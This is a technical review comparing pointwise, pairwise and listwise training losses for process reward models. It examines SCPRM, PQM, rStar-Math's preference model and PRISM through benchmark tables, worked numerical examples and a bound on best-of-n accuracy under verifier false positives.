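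- **PRM**, the vanilla model. Yun and colleagues train theirs with cross-entropy on a right-or-wrong label for each step.
- **CRM**, from Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*. It uses the same sum of log(1 − risk) as SCPRM but learns it from absolute labels.
- **PQM**, from Li and Li, which ranks the steps inside one solution.

The main measure was pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the positive path gets the higher reward. Guessing would give 50%. The table shows the results with Llama3.1-8B, including two versions of SCPRM with a part removed. The figures are means and standard deviations over five data splits.

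| Reward model | Medical | Legal | CWQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCPRM | 95.34 ± 1.61 | 88.11 ± 1.47 | 81.87 ± 1.51 |
| PRM | 91.83 ± 1.91 | 86.70 ± 2.06 | 80.24 ± 1.84 |
| CRM | 91.54 ± 0.94 | 87.03 ± 1.58 | 79.56 ± 1.26 |
| PQM | 81.36 ± 3.46 | 70.29 ± 3.26 | 72.98 ± 2.33 |
| SCPRM without closeness term | 89.73 ± 1.26 | 80.34 ± 1.44 | 71.26 ± 1.27 |
| SCPRM without risk sum | 84.17 ± 2.78 | 78.26 ± 3.48 | 70.05 ± 3.97 |

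SCPRM came first with every base model on every data set. Its lead over the PRM ranged from 0.67 to 3.54 points, while the standard deviations were mostly between 1 and 2. The medical leads of about 3.5 points with the two larger base models look real. Any one of the legal leads, which ranged from 0.67 to 1.81 points, could easily be noise, but SCPRM's lead in all nine comparisons is some evidence of a real advantage.

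Pairwise accuracy also favours SCPRM, because its main loss optimises nearly the same thing. The PRM was trained to label steps, yet it came within a few points of SCPRM at ranking paths. On CWQ, Chen and colleagues made the negative paths by replacing an entity or relation at random, which may make them easier to reject than the plausible mistakes that occur in a real search.

PQM came last in every comparison, between 6.65 and 19.68 points behind SCPRM, even though it is also a ranking method. This is weak evidence against ranking in general, because PQM's training never compares one path with another, while the test consists only of such comparisons. PQM does much better at choosing among solutions to mathematics problems. When Zhang and colleagues had reward models pick from 128 solutions to each MATH500 problem, using a Qwen2.5-3B base, PQM chose correctly 55.8% of the time, compared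 with 54.6% for a PRM and 56.6% for CRM.

The other main result is Hits@k, the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the top k. SCPRM's search, with Llama3.1-8B, competed against two systems that prompt GPT-4o-mini to explore the graph and have no trained reward model:

| System | Medical, k = 3 | Legal, k = 3 | CWQ, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCPRM with tree search | 85.02 | 82.32 | 73.29 |
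| Think-on-Graph | 83.06 | 80.69 | 70.87 |
| ReKG-MCTS | 82.47 | 81.26 | 72.78 |

SCPRM's average gain over the better rival is 1.18 points, which is at best marginal given its standard deviations of 1.89, 2.24 and 3.27 on these tests. The result is respectable for an open model with eight billion parameters, but comparing a trained system with a prompted one can't isolate the effect of the loss function.

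### Where the lead comes from

No experiment in *SCPRM* replaces the pairwise loss with a pointwise one. The ablations instead remove parts of the reward, and they suggest that the closeness term accounts for SCPRM's lead. Without it, SCPRM loses 5.6 points on the medical questions, 7.8 on the legal ones and 10.6 on CWQ, and falls below both the PRM and CRM on all three. The closeness term is trained partly on an absolute target, which gives SCPRM information about the question's schema that the other models' published training methods don't include.

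CRM offers a rough control for the loss, because its score has the same form as SCPRM's without the closeness term. Write S for the product of (1 − p) over all steps, which is the estimated chance that the whole path is sound. CRM's loss is −log S for a correct path. For an incorrect path whose first error is at step z, it is

$$-\log(1 - S) \;-\; \log\left[\,p_z \prod_{t<z}(1-p_t)\right].$$

The bracket is the probability that the first error occurs exactly at z. With the risks in the example, the positive path has S = 0.77 and a loss of 0.26. The negative path has S = 0.34, and its two terms are 0.42 and 0.56. Unlike the pairwise losses, these losses also train the risk at step 1, because the first error can only be at step 2 if step 1 is sound.

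CRM beats SCPRM without its closeness term by 1.8 points on the medical questions, 6.7 on the legal ones and 8.3 on CWQ. These gaps suggest that absolute labels worked better than ranking for the same kind of score, but Chen and colleagues do not report whether they retrained SCPRM without the term or only left it out of the final score. Leaving it out without retraining would have put SCPRM at a disadvantage.

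The paper also gives few details about the baselines. It uses the published code for each and the same base models, but does not specify which step labels each baseline learned from or how the PRM's step scores were combined into a path score. The models in the table therefore differ in their losses, how they combine steps, their use of a schema and possibly their labels. Because the positive and negative labels belong to individual paths, the same data could have trained a pointwise version of SCPRM for a cleaner test.

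To test robustness, Chen and colleagues corrupted between 10% and 50% of the training schemas, and performance declined gradually. This shows that the method tolerates some errors in the closeness target. But they did not test mislabelled pairs, so this experiment also lacks the evidence needed to argue for ranking.

### Changing only the loss

Other work on knowledge graphs ranks whole paths without testing that choice. *DAMR* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trains the path scorer for its tree search with a Bradley-Terry loss without a margin. On CWQ, the top answer was right 78.0% of the time with the trained scorer, 74.9% with GPT-4.1 in its place and 74.3% with no scorer. The trained scorer evidently helps, but these results don't separate the effect of training from the effect of the pairwise loss.

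An older experiment does change the loss. Jia and Chen (2022), in *Better Query Graph Selection for Knowledge Base Question Answering*, used the language model BERT to score candidate queries to a knowledge base. They trained it with cross-entropy on right-or-wrong labels, with a pairwise hinge loss, and with a *listwise* loss that compares one good candidate with several bad ones at once. They measured F1, which combines the share of returned answers that are correct with the share of correct answers returned:

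| Test set | Pointwise | Pairwise | Listwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions | 52.4 | 53.7 | 55.3 |
| ComplexQuestions | 38.4 | 42.7 | 44.4 |

Comparing candidates helped on both datasets, and it helped more on ComplexQuestions. That dataset had only 1,000 training questions, so the size of its gain is uncertain.

The more recent *Reward on Path* (Gao, Lei and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the missing SCPRM experiment. It trained a small path scorer with different losses, keeping the architecture, candidate paths and training settings the same. The pointwise version used cross-entropy, with a label of 1 for any path that reaches a correct answer. The pairwise version used a hinge loss with a margin of 1, following *RJE* (2025), a question-answering system with a path ranker. It compared every path that reaches a correct answer with every path that doesn't.

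Both versions treat lucky paths as positive. In one example from Gao and colleagues, the relation paths "nationality" and "sibling → nationality" lead to the same countries, but only the longer one follows the question. Their own loss groups all the paths that reach the same answer into a *bag*. It averages the paths' predictions, giving higher-scoring paths more weight, and trains that average towards 1.

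Suppose "sibling → nationality" has a raw score of 2 and "nationality" has −2, which the logistic function converts to predictions of 0.88 and 0.12. If both paths are labeled 1, pointwise cross-entropy gives a total loss of 2.25, nearly all of it from the lucky path, "nationality", so training would raise that path's score. When the paths are scored together as a bag, their weights are 0.98 and 0.02, the weighted average prediction is 0.87, and the loss is only 0.14. One good path is enough to keep the loss low, so the other path's score can stay low. A separate penalty lowers each path's score in proportion to the share of wrong entities it retrieves.

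Gao and colleagues used each scorer to train a model that proposes paths, and GPT-4o then answered the questions from the facts those paths retrieved. They also checked how often each scorer ranked the human-annotated reference path first among the paths that reach an answer. The WebQSP benchmark has simpler questions than CWQ.

| Measure (%) | Pointwise | Pairwise | Bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers, F1, WebQSP | 75.9 | 76.1 | 81.9 |
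| Final answers, F1, CWQ | 57.5 | 57.9 | 62.8 |
| Reference path first, WebQSP training questions | 55.7 | 72.8 | 90.2 |
| Reference path first, CWQ training questions | 25.7 | 30.0 | 71.8 |
| Reference path first, WebQSP development questions | 69.8 | 69.1 | 88.3 |
| Reference path first, CWQ development questions | 33.9 | 37.2 | 70.3 |

The pairwise scorer beat the pointwise one by 0.2 and 0.4 points on final answers. Repeated runs of the full system on WebQSP had a standard deviation of 0.6, so these differences mean little. The bag loss added about five or six points on both benchmarks. It is closer to a pointwise loss than a pairwise one, because it trains predictions towards 1 or 0 and never compares a good path with a bad one.

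The reference-path results give some support to ranking. On the WebQSP training questions, the pairwise scorer beat the pointwise one by 17 points. This is probably because cross-entropy keeps pushing the score of every path that reaches an answer towards 1, which erases the differences between good and lucky paths, while the hinge loss stops once a path has cleared the margin. Chen and colleagues expect similar harm from fitting each path separately. But the advantage disappeared on the WebQSP development questions, which the scorers had not trained on, and shrank to 3.3 points on the CWQ development questions.

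The choice of positive paths mattered much more than the choice between pointwise and pairwise losses. SCPRM deals with lucky paths before training by not counting any path with a faulty step as positive. That filter may improve its results as much as the ranking loss does, and a pointwise model could use it too.

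## Ranking the steps inside one solution

Li and Li's Process Q-value Model (PQM), from October 2024, compares the steps within a single solution, whereas SCPRM compares one path with another. PQM learns to score correct steps above wrong ones and later correct steps above earlier correct ones.

They object that cross-entropy computes a separate penalty for each step. When solution B has labels of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the penalty at step 3 doesn't depend on the model's score for step 2. But the steps are connected, because each one changes the chance of reaching the right answer. The objection applies only to the penalty, since a PRM trained with cross-entropy still takes the earlier steps as input when it scores a new one.

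### Why success rates should rise and fall

PQM's Q-value for a step is the log-odds that an ideal solver continuing from that step reaches the right answer. Li and Li assume that after a correct prefix, this solver's next step is much more likely to be right than wrong, and that the solver reaches the right answer more often from a correct prefix than from a wrong one.

Take an earlier step n and a later step m. Let a be the success rate when the prefix through step m is correct, and b the lower rate when it contains an error. If step n is correct, the solver is still correct at step m with some probability u. The success rate at step n is then

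$$P_n = u\,a + (1-u)\,b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a - P_n = (1-u)(a-b) > 0.$$

The rate is higher at the later correct step because the solver has got past one more opportunity to make a mistake. If step n is wrong, the solver repairs the error by step m with some small probability v, and

$$P_n = v\,a + (1-v)\,b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P_n - b = v(a-b) > 0.$$

The rate is lower at the later wrong step because one opportunity for repair has gone.

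Suppose that a is 0.9, b is 0.1, u is 0.95 and v is 0.05. The success rate goes from 0.86 to 0.90 along the correct steps and from 0.14 to 0.10 along the wrong ones. If the solver gets the first step right 95% of the time, its success rate before writing anything is 0.95 × 0.86 + 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.824. A correct first step raises this by 0.036, while a wrong one lowers it by 0.684, which is 19 times as much. Writing Q₀ for the value of the bare question, the full ordering is

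$$Q_{\text{last wrong}} < \dots < Q_{\text{first wrong}} \ll Q_0 < Q_{\text{first correct}} < \dots < Q_{\text{last correct}}.$$

The derivation gives every correct prefix of the same length the same success rate, which is not true of real solutions. Hu, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Coarse-to-Fine Process Reward Modeling for Mathematical Reasoning*, give an example in which three consecutive correct steps repeat the same reasoning. A repeated step barely changes the success rate, but the ordering requires it to score higher than the step before it.

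Li and Li checked the ordering with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in place of the ideal solver. They sampled 32 continuations from each step of 256 solutions. Success rates were mostly above 0.5 after correct steps and below 0.15 after wrong ones, and they moved in the predicted directions. These are averages over many solutions, so they support the ordering only as a tendency.

If the solver never erred after a correct step and never recovered from a wrong one, the success rates would be 1 and 0. Cross-entropy uses these values as its targets, so Li and Li describe classification as a special case of their framework.

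### The loss, term by term

Let C be the set of correct steps in a solution and W the set of wrong ones. The version of the loss that Li and Li use in practice is

$$L = -\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{t=0}^{|C|} \log \frac{e^{Q_{c_t}}}{\sum_{q=0}^{t} e^{Q_{c_q}} + \sum_{w \in W} e^{Q_w + \zeta}}, \qquad Q_{c_0} = Q_0 = 0.$$

The loss has one term for the bare question (t = 0) and one for each correct step. The denominator sums the exponentiated scores of the step, everything correct before it, and all the wrong steps, with ζ (zeta) added to each wrong step's score before exponentiating. The fraction is close to 1 only if the step scores well above everything else in the denominator. If the only other entry is one wrong step, the fraction is σ(Q_c − Q_w − ζ), which is the Bradley-Terry probability with a margin of ζ. With more entries, the loss is listwise, adapted from the Plackett-Luce model for ranking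 more than two items.

Suppose a model scores solution B's steps 0.5, 1, −3 and −4, and ζ is 2. The two wrong steps together contribute e⁻¹ + e⁻² = 0.50 to every denominator:

| Term | Its own exponential | Earlier correct items | Wrong steps | Fraction | −log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 1.00 | none | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Step 1 | 1.65 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Step 2 | 2.72 | 2.65 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.77 |

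The terms add up to 1.83, and dividing by the two correct steps gives a loss of 0.91.

### An absolute anchor in a ranking loss

Adding the same constant to every step score changes this loss, unlike an ordinary pairwise loss, because Q₀ stays at 0. Adding 3 to all four of B's step scores raises the loss from 0.91 to 1.65, and subtracting 3 raises it to 2.42. In every solution, the loss pushes correct steps above 0 and wrong steps well below −ζ.

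Fixing Q₀ helps with best-of-n, which compares scores across solutions, something PQM's training never does. Zhang and colleagues, who built CRM, argue that PQM's scores are not comparable across solutions because shifting all the scores in one solution preserves their order. Their argument holds for the theoretical ordering but not for the loss with Q₀ fixed. However, fixing Q₀ does not guarantee good rankings, and PQM came last at ranking knowledge-graph paths.

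Li and Li set Q₀ to 0 to simplify the computation, although the true value is higher for an easy question than for a hard one. This does no harm in best-of-n, because all solutions to one question share the same starting point, but it makes σ(Q) unreliable as a success probability.

### A seven-step example

Li and Li illustrate the difference with the equation x = √(11 − 2x) + 4, whose only solution is 5. Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote the attempt below, which goes wrong at step 4 by turning −2x into 2x.

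| Step | Result | Cross-entropy score | PQM, σ(Q) | PQM, Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x − 4 = √(11 − 2x) | 0.916 | 0.424 | −0.308 |
| 2 | Square both sides | 0.882 | 0.487 | −0.053 |
| 3 | x² − 8x + 16 = 11 − 2x | 0.848 | 0.482 | −0.070 |
| 4 | x² − 8x + 5 = 2x | 0.628 | 0.004 | −5.445 |
| 5 | x² − 10x + 5 = 0 | 0.584 | 0.004 | −5.493 |
| 6 | (x − 5)(x − 1) = 0 | 0.489 | 0.002 | −6.164 |
| 7 | The answer is 5 and 1 | 0.399 | 0.001 | −6.811 |

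PQM's score drops sharply at the faulty step, while the cross-entropy score declines gradually from the start and stays above 0.5 until step 6. But PQM scores the three correct steps slightly below 0, so the anchor holds only approximately.

Li and Li rate a solution by its lowest step score. Among four more solutions to the same equation, the one that correctly answers 5 scores −1.41 and the others score −3.64, −6.38 and −6.50, so best-of-n would choose correctly. A cut-off on individual steps would work less well, because one of the wrong solutions has a faulty step that scores −1.28, higher than the last step of the right solution.

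### Results from 2024

For their main experiment, Li and Li trained every model from DeepSeek-Math-7B, mostly on the Math-Shepherd data, about 440,000 solutions with step labels from sampled continuations. Three language models then wrote 128 solutions to each of the 500 problems in MATH500. The table shows how often the selected solution was right, in percent:

| Reward model | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | MuggleMath-13B | Llama-3-70B-Instruct |
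|---|---|---|---|
| None (a single solution) | 24.4 | 18.4 | 37.4 |
| ORM | 38.2 | 28.2 | 43.2 |
| Squared error, 0/1 labels | 38.4 | 34.0 | 38.0 |
| Squared error, tree-search values | 27.0 | 26.8 | 41.4 |
| Cross-entropy | 42.0 | 37.0 | 39.8 |
| PQM, ζ = 2 | 41.2 | 35.0 | 51.4 |
| PQM, ζ = 4 | 44.6 | 39.0 | 47.8 |

The headline result, a rise from 39.8% with cross-entropy to 51.4% with PQM on solutions by Llama-3-70B-Instruct, is also the most favourable comparison in the table. With the same margin of 2, PQM scored slightly lower than cross-entropy on the other two sets of solutions. On GSM-Plus, a set of altered grade-school problems, PQM led by 1.2 to 4.3 points.

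Part of the headline gap arises because cross-entropy got worse with more Llama solutions, falling from 43.6% with 8 to 39.8% with 128. A larger sample contains more wrong solutions that might score very highly, so false positives do more damage. PQM with a margin of 2 improved over the same range, from 47.6% to 51.4%. It also did better than cross-entropy in a beam search, with 31.6% against 26.4% for one solver and 29.2% against 24.2% for another.

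The squared-error model with tree-search values is a poor test of that loss. Li and Li took half of its training data from Math-Shepherd and the rest from their own tree search, so both the data and the targets differ from PQM's. The version with 0/1 labels is a fairer comparison, and PQM with its margin set to 4 beat it by 5 to 10 points.

Li and Li also describe PQM as more sample-efficient, but it clearly leads only with most of the training data. With half the data or less, models trained with either loss selected MetaMath-Mistral solutions that were right less than 20% of the time, worse than picking at random. With three quarters of the data, PQM reached 38.0% and cross-entropy 33.6%.

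The choice of base model can matter more than any of this. With the same PQM loss and the MetaMath-Mistral solutions, a reward model built on Qwen2-Math-1.5B reached 33.2%, and one built on the instruction-tuned version reached 47.6%.

### What the margin does

Li and Li varied the margin in a separate experiment on about 390,000 shorter solutions. In each cell below, the first number is for the practical loss and the second is for the theoretical loss, which also ranks the wrong steps against each other. All numbers are for the best of 128 solutions on MATH500.

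| Margin ζ | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | MuggleMath-13B | Llama-3-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.4 / 33.0 | 28.0 / 26.2 | 46.6 / 37.4 |
| 2 | 43.8 / 38.0 | 37.4 / 32.0 | 50.4 / 48.6 |
| 4 | 44.6 / 40.2 | 37.4 / 34.8 | 48.2 / 46.0 |
| 8 | 44.6 / 35.6 | 38.8 / 32.6 | 46.0 / 37.4 |
| 16 | 39.2 / 38.0 | 35.0 / 32.6 | 39.0 / 44.2 |

Without a margin, the practical loss scores well below the 42.0% and 37.0% that cross-entropy reached on the first two sets of solutions, although cross-entropy had somewhat more training data. The practical loss still scores higher on the Llama solutions. With a margin of 16, it scores below cross-entropy on all three sets. Its lead over cross-entropy therefore depends on choosing a suitable margin as well as on ranking.

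Margins made little difference in the experiments on general reward models, where they applied to every pair. In PQM, the margin applies only between correct and wrong steps, and not between one correct step and another, so it changes which comparisons dominate training. The gradient pushes each rival's score down in proportion to its share of the denominator. Take the term for solution B's second step, with the scores used earlier:

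| Margin ζ | Share of the earlier correct items | Share of the wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 1% |
| 4 | 29% | 41% |
| 16 | almost 0% | almost 100% |

With no margin, this term mostly lowers the scores of the question and step 1, neither of which contains a mistake, and has little effect on the wrong steps. With a margin of 16, it does not order the correct steps until the model scores the wrong ones much lower. Li and Li give the same explanation for why moderate margins work best. The loss levelled off after about 200 training steps at every margin, so slow training does not explain the difference.

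### Noise in the labels after the first error

Ranking the wrong steps among themselves lowered accuracy in 14 of the 15 cells, probably because Math-Shepherd's labels contain no information about which wrong step is worse. Once a step fails the continuation test, the procedure marks every later step as wrong without testing it. The theoretical loss then trains the model to score the last wrong step below the one before it only because of its position.

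Some steps after a mistake may be sound, or may even repair it, so the correct label for them is often unclear. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) argues that later steps inherit the error, which makes their individual correctness ill-defined. For example, Solution B's last step, x = 7, follows correctly from a faulty equation, and an annotator could defend labelling it either correct or incorrect.

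Li and Li also tried leaving every wrong step after the first out of the loss. With a margin of 4, accuracy fell from 44.6% to 40.8% on the MetaMath-Mistral solutions, but rose from 37.4% to 38.6% on MuggleMath's and from 48.2% to 49.8% on Llama's. The later steps seem to carry little useful information as long as the loss doesn't rank them against each other.

### Later tests on choosing a solution

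The broadest later comparison is by Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*. They propose scoring each solution in both directions, so that a contradiction near the end can lower the score of an early step. As baselines, they trained ordinary left-to-right models with cross-entropy, squared error and the PQM loss with a margin of 4. All the models learned from Math-Shepherd and chose among the solutions that Li and Li had collected. Averaging over MATH500 and GSM-Plus, the three sources of solutions, and sample sizes from 8 to 128 gives these accuracies:

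| Base model | Cross-entropy | Squared error | PQM loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rho-Math-1B | 34.1 | 36.4 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 45.7 | 48.0 | 48.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 45.5 | 48.5 | 47.0 |
| Average | 41.7 | 44.3 | 44.5 |

The PQM loss was best in 10 of the 18 combinations of base model, benchmark and solution source, squared error in 7 and cross-entropy in 1. PQM's wins came mostly from the two small models, while squared error won five of the six combinations with the 7B model. Overall, squared error, a pointwise loss, improved on cross-entropy by nearly as much as PQM did, so PQM's advantage over cross-entropy is weak evidence that ranking itself helps.

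This conflicts with Li and Li's result that squared error did clearly worse than PQM, even though both teams used DeepSeek-Math-7B and the same data set. Training settings may explain the difference, since the later study used a single random seed and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 2 × 10⁻⁶ in Li and Li's margin experiments. Scoring in both directions helped more than changing the loss. It improved all 54 combinations of setting and loss, by a relative 10.6% on average, while switching from cross-entropy to the PQM loss gained about 6.5%.

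Hu and colleagues compared the losses on PRM800K, the dataset of human step labels from Lightman and colleagues, and averaged the results over five runs. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PQM reached 84.1% on MATH500, compared with 82.0% for cross-entropy and 81.8% for squared error. With the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, PQM and cross-entropy were nearly level at 75.3% and 75.4%, while squared error reached 71.7%.

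They also tested whether redundant steps reduce PQM's accuracy by adding training examples in which adjacent steps are merged into one. Merging two steps at a time improved PQM by about a point on MATH500, but also improved the pointwise models, so redundancy does not seem to be a problem specific to ranking. Merging up to four at a time lowered PQM's MATH500 accuracy below its original level.

Two studies from 2026 measured slightly lower accuracy for PQM than for models trained with other losses. Jia and colleagues measured 52.0% on MATH500 for PQM with a margin of 2, and 53.8% for a cross-entropy model trained on the same labels. PQM was ahead on solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and behind on those by two other models. However, Jia and colleagues scored each solution by its lowest step score for PQM and by the product of its step scores for the cross-entropy model. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026),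 in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, used labels from sampled continuations and measured 44.0% for PQM and 45.4% for both pointwise losses, a difference of seven problems out of 500.

### Later tests on finding the first error

PQM's sudden drop in the seven-step example suggests that it should be good at locating mistakes. ProcessBench tests this with 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the first error, if there was one. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on error-free ones. The averages over the benchmark's four parts are:

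| Study and base model | Cross-entropy | Squared error | PQM loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Gao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7 | 21.3 | 23.8 |
| Jia and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | 21.8 | – | 30.2 |
| Jia and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.8 | – | 38.1 |
| Lee and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 27.7 | 31.0 | 37.9 |

PQM scores 8 to 10 points higher than cross-entropy in three of the four rows. In the first row, cross-entropy scores highest on three of the four parts of the benchmark, and squared error scores highest on the easiest.

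The cut-off between right and wrong steps may account for some of this disagreement, since a ranking loss does not supply one. On the seven-step example, a cut-off of 0.5 on σ(Q) would reject the first step, while a cut-off of 0.2 would correctly pick out step 4. Jia and colleagues chose the cut-off for PQM that gave the best F1 on one part of ProcessBench, but used the cross-entropy model's own right-or-wrong predictions without tuning. That favours PQM, but probably not by enough to explain a 10-point lead.

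Jia and colleagues' own model used only the final answer as a label, with no step labels, and did better than PQM. It predicts the chance that each prefix contains an error and pools these predictions in much the same way as the bag loss for knowledge-graph paths. With the 7B base model, it reached an F1 of 40.2 on ProcessBench and 55.2% on MATH500, compared with 38.1 and 52.0% for PQM.

Lee and colleagues also changed the labels while keeping the three losses. Their new labels measure how much a step raises a language model's probability of the correct answer relative to wrong answers. With these labels, the three losses scored between 34.6 and 35.6 on ProcessBench. On PRMBench, a broader test of step-level errors, the new labels raised the score for every loss by 11 to 20 points, while scores for the three losses differed by at most 7 points under either set of labels.

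## Comparing alternative next steps after the same beginning

PQM ranks steps from different points in one solution, so the steps it compares have different prefixes. A more controlled comparison uses two candidates for the same next step, so that only the new step differs. For example, it could use the third steps of solutions A and B if their first two steps are identical.

Independent solutions rarely keep the same wording for long, so ordinary data contains few pairs of alternative next steps that follow the same beginning. Tree search produces these pairs as a by-product, because each node in the tree has several candidate steps below it.

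### How rStar-Math builds its pairs

Guan and colleagues use these sibling steps to train the *process preference model* (PPM) in their rStar-Math system. For each step of a problem, a language model proposes eight candidates by default, each with a few lines of Python. The search drops any candidate whose code fails to run, then assigns Q-values to the rest.

Suppose six candidates for the third step of the algebra problem have Q-values of 0.5, 0.375, 0, −0.25, −0.75 and −1. The top two become positive steps, the bottom two become negative steps, and the middle two drop out. The positive steps must also lead to a correct answer and the negative steps to an incorrect one. The loss averages over the four possible pairs:

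$$L = -\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{2}\sum_{j=1}^{2}\log \sigma(r^+_i - r^-_j).$$

The Q-values serve only to pick the steps, so a candidate with a value of 0.9 instead of 0.5 would give the same loss. The loss has no margin, but a tanh function keeps every score between −1 and 1, so the gap between two scores cannot exceed 2 and no pair's gradient weight can fall below 0.12.

The last step needs a different rule, because identical reasoning rarely ends in two different answers. For this step, Guan and colleagues pair the two correct whole solutions with the highest average Q-values against the two incorrect ones with the lowest. Only these pairs have different beginnings. They probably matter a lot, because rStar-Math returns the solution with the highest PPM score, and the pairs that share a beginning don't directly train the PPM to compare one solution with another.

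### Noisy values with a reliable order

Guan and colleagues distrust exact Q-values because it is hard to tell the best of several correct steps from the average ones, and no easier to grade wrong steps. They point out that even expert annotators do this inconsistently.

Imprecise estimates of success rates can still usually put two steps in the right order. Suppose two steps have true success rates of 0.75 and 0.25, and each rate is estimated from eight independent continuations. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.15, yet the better step gets the higher estimate 97% of the time, and the worse step does so less than 1% of the time. If the true rates are 0.75 and 0.70, the worse step gets the higher estimate 31% of the time. Keeping only the best and worst candidates avoids many comparisons between steps with such similar success rates.

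The selection rule still picks two best and two worst steps when all the candidates are about equally good. The earlier paper *Advancing Process Verification for Large Language Models via Tree-Based Preference Learning* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reduces this problem by pairing sibling steps only if their measured success rates differ by at least 0.375. With eight continuations per step, though, two steps that both have a true success rate of 50% would still differ by that much in 21% of cases. Siblings can also be near-duplicates that differ only in formatting, which is one reason the training procedure in *MASPRM* (2025), a reward model for teams of language-model agents, uses at most eight pairs from each tree.

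He and colleagues trained their model on grade-school problems and had it choose among 64 solutions to each test problem. On solutions by Mistral-7B, it reached 82.8% on GSM8K and 26.8% on MATH500, compared with 74.9% and 21.2% for a cross-entropy model trained on Math-Shepherd labels. On solutions by WizardMath-7B, a stronger solver, its leads were smaller, at 1.0 and 0.4 points. The two reward models learned from different data, so the loss is only one possible reason for the gap. The loss adds a term for every step after the two paths split, and those later terms compare steps with different prefixes.

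### The ablation against Q-value regression

Guan and colleagues' own comparison is closer to a test of the loss. Their squared-error regression model, which they call PQM, differs from Li and Li's PQM, which learns from rankings.

The PPM beat the regression model by 2.4 points on Olympiad Bench, 1.4 on College Math and 0.4 on GSM8K. Guan and colleagues attribute the regression model's weakness on harder benchmarks to imprecise Q-values. That is plausible, but the PPM led by a single problem on each of AMC and AIME.

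The two models were also trained on different steps. The PPM compared competing siblings, while the regression model predicted the value of every step in complete solutions. So the PPM's advantage could come from the choice of steps as well as from the loss. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) includes a small re-test of the approach on 100 problems.

Scoring steps during a search mattered more than the choice of loss. Guan and colleagues also trained an outcome reward model with a pairwise loss and used it to choose among complete solutions, which solved 82.6% of the MATH problems. Tree search with the regression model solved 88.2%, and replacing that model with the pairwise-trained process preference model added only 1.2 points.

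### Class imbalance and over-credited steps

Guan and colleagues prefer pairs because the numerical targets are noisy. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, prefer them because pointwise training makes PRMs score wrong steps too highly. Their method, PRISM, fine-tunes an existing PRM on pairs of steps that share a prefix.

In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct, but only 14.2% of the solutions end correctly. Much of this gap comes from how Lightman and colleagues collected the data. In a small first phase, 85.1% of solutions ended correctly. The share fell to 13.2% in the rest of the data, for which the team deliberately chose wrong solutions that their current PRM rated highly. Annotators stopped at the first mistake in these solutions, so each one could supply many positive labels but only one negative.

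With cross-entropy loss, this imbalance affects the scores. If a model cannot distinguish right steps from wrong ones, its loss is lowest when it outputs the share of positive labels, which is 0.73 here and would be 0.5 if the labels were balanced. A developer who accepts every step scored above 0.5 would therefore accept all the steps the model cannot classify.

There is good evidence that many PRMs accept too many wrong steps. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench*, a test of 83,456 labelled steps, mostly by having GPT-4o rewrite correct PRM800K solutions to contain errors. ReasonEval-7B classified 95.5% of the correct steps correctly but only 21.2% of the wrong ones. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the model that Agrawal and colleagues start from, scored 95.4% and 30.7%. Skywork-7B had the opposite bias, classifying only 30.1% of the correct steps correctly but 79.7% of the wrong ones.

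It is less clear whether class imbalance causes the bias. Only about 16% of the steps in PRMBench are wrong, a smaller share than in PRM800K, so a well-calibrated model would accept doubtful steps even more often there. A fixed cut-off can therefore produce a high false-positive rate even when the scores are not distorted.

### A ceiling on best-of-n

Agrawal and colleagues argue that false positives do more damage than false negatives, and they prove a version of this claim for best-of-n. Suppose each sampled solution is correct with probability p. A verifier accepts every correct solution and accepts an incorrect one with probability a, the false-positive rate. The developer then picks any accepted solution.

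Out of many samples, a share p is right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)a is wrong and accepted. As n grows, the chance that at least one solution passes approaches 1, and the accuracy approaches the share of accepted solutions that are right:

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} P_n = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,a}.$$

More samples cannot raise accuracy above this limit. If the verifier instead makes only false negatives, the limit is 1 because every solution it accepts is correct, though the developer has to wait longer for one.

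The false-positive rate a on PRMBench was 0.69 before PRISM training and 0.47 after. For p = 0.4, these rates give limits of about 0.49 and 0.59. The limits are only illustrations, because PRMBench measures the rates for single steps and the theorem applies to rates for whole solutions.

False negatives stop being harmless once the verifier makes both kinds of mistake. If it rejects a right solution with probability b, the limit becomes

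$$\frac{p(1-b)}{p(1-b) + (1-p)\,a}.$$

PRISM raises the false-negative rate on PRMBench from 4.27% to 12.69%. With these rates, the formula gives limits of 0.48 and 0.55, so about a quarter of the illustrated gain disappears. The same limit appears in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), which also shows that taking a majority vote over repeated checks lowers the limit if voting increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true acceptances.

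Before PRISM, *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) had shown that when a model resamples programs until one passes its tests, false positives cap its accuracy, whatever the computing budget. The cap is lowest on hard problems. With p = 0.05 and a = 0.47, for example, only 10% of the accepted solutions would be right. The paper also found that the best number of attempts is often below ten when wrong answers are penalized. Similarly, *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) used human checks and found more false positives among accepted answers when the model had needed more attempts.

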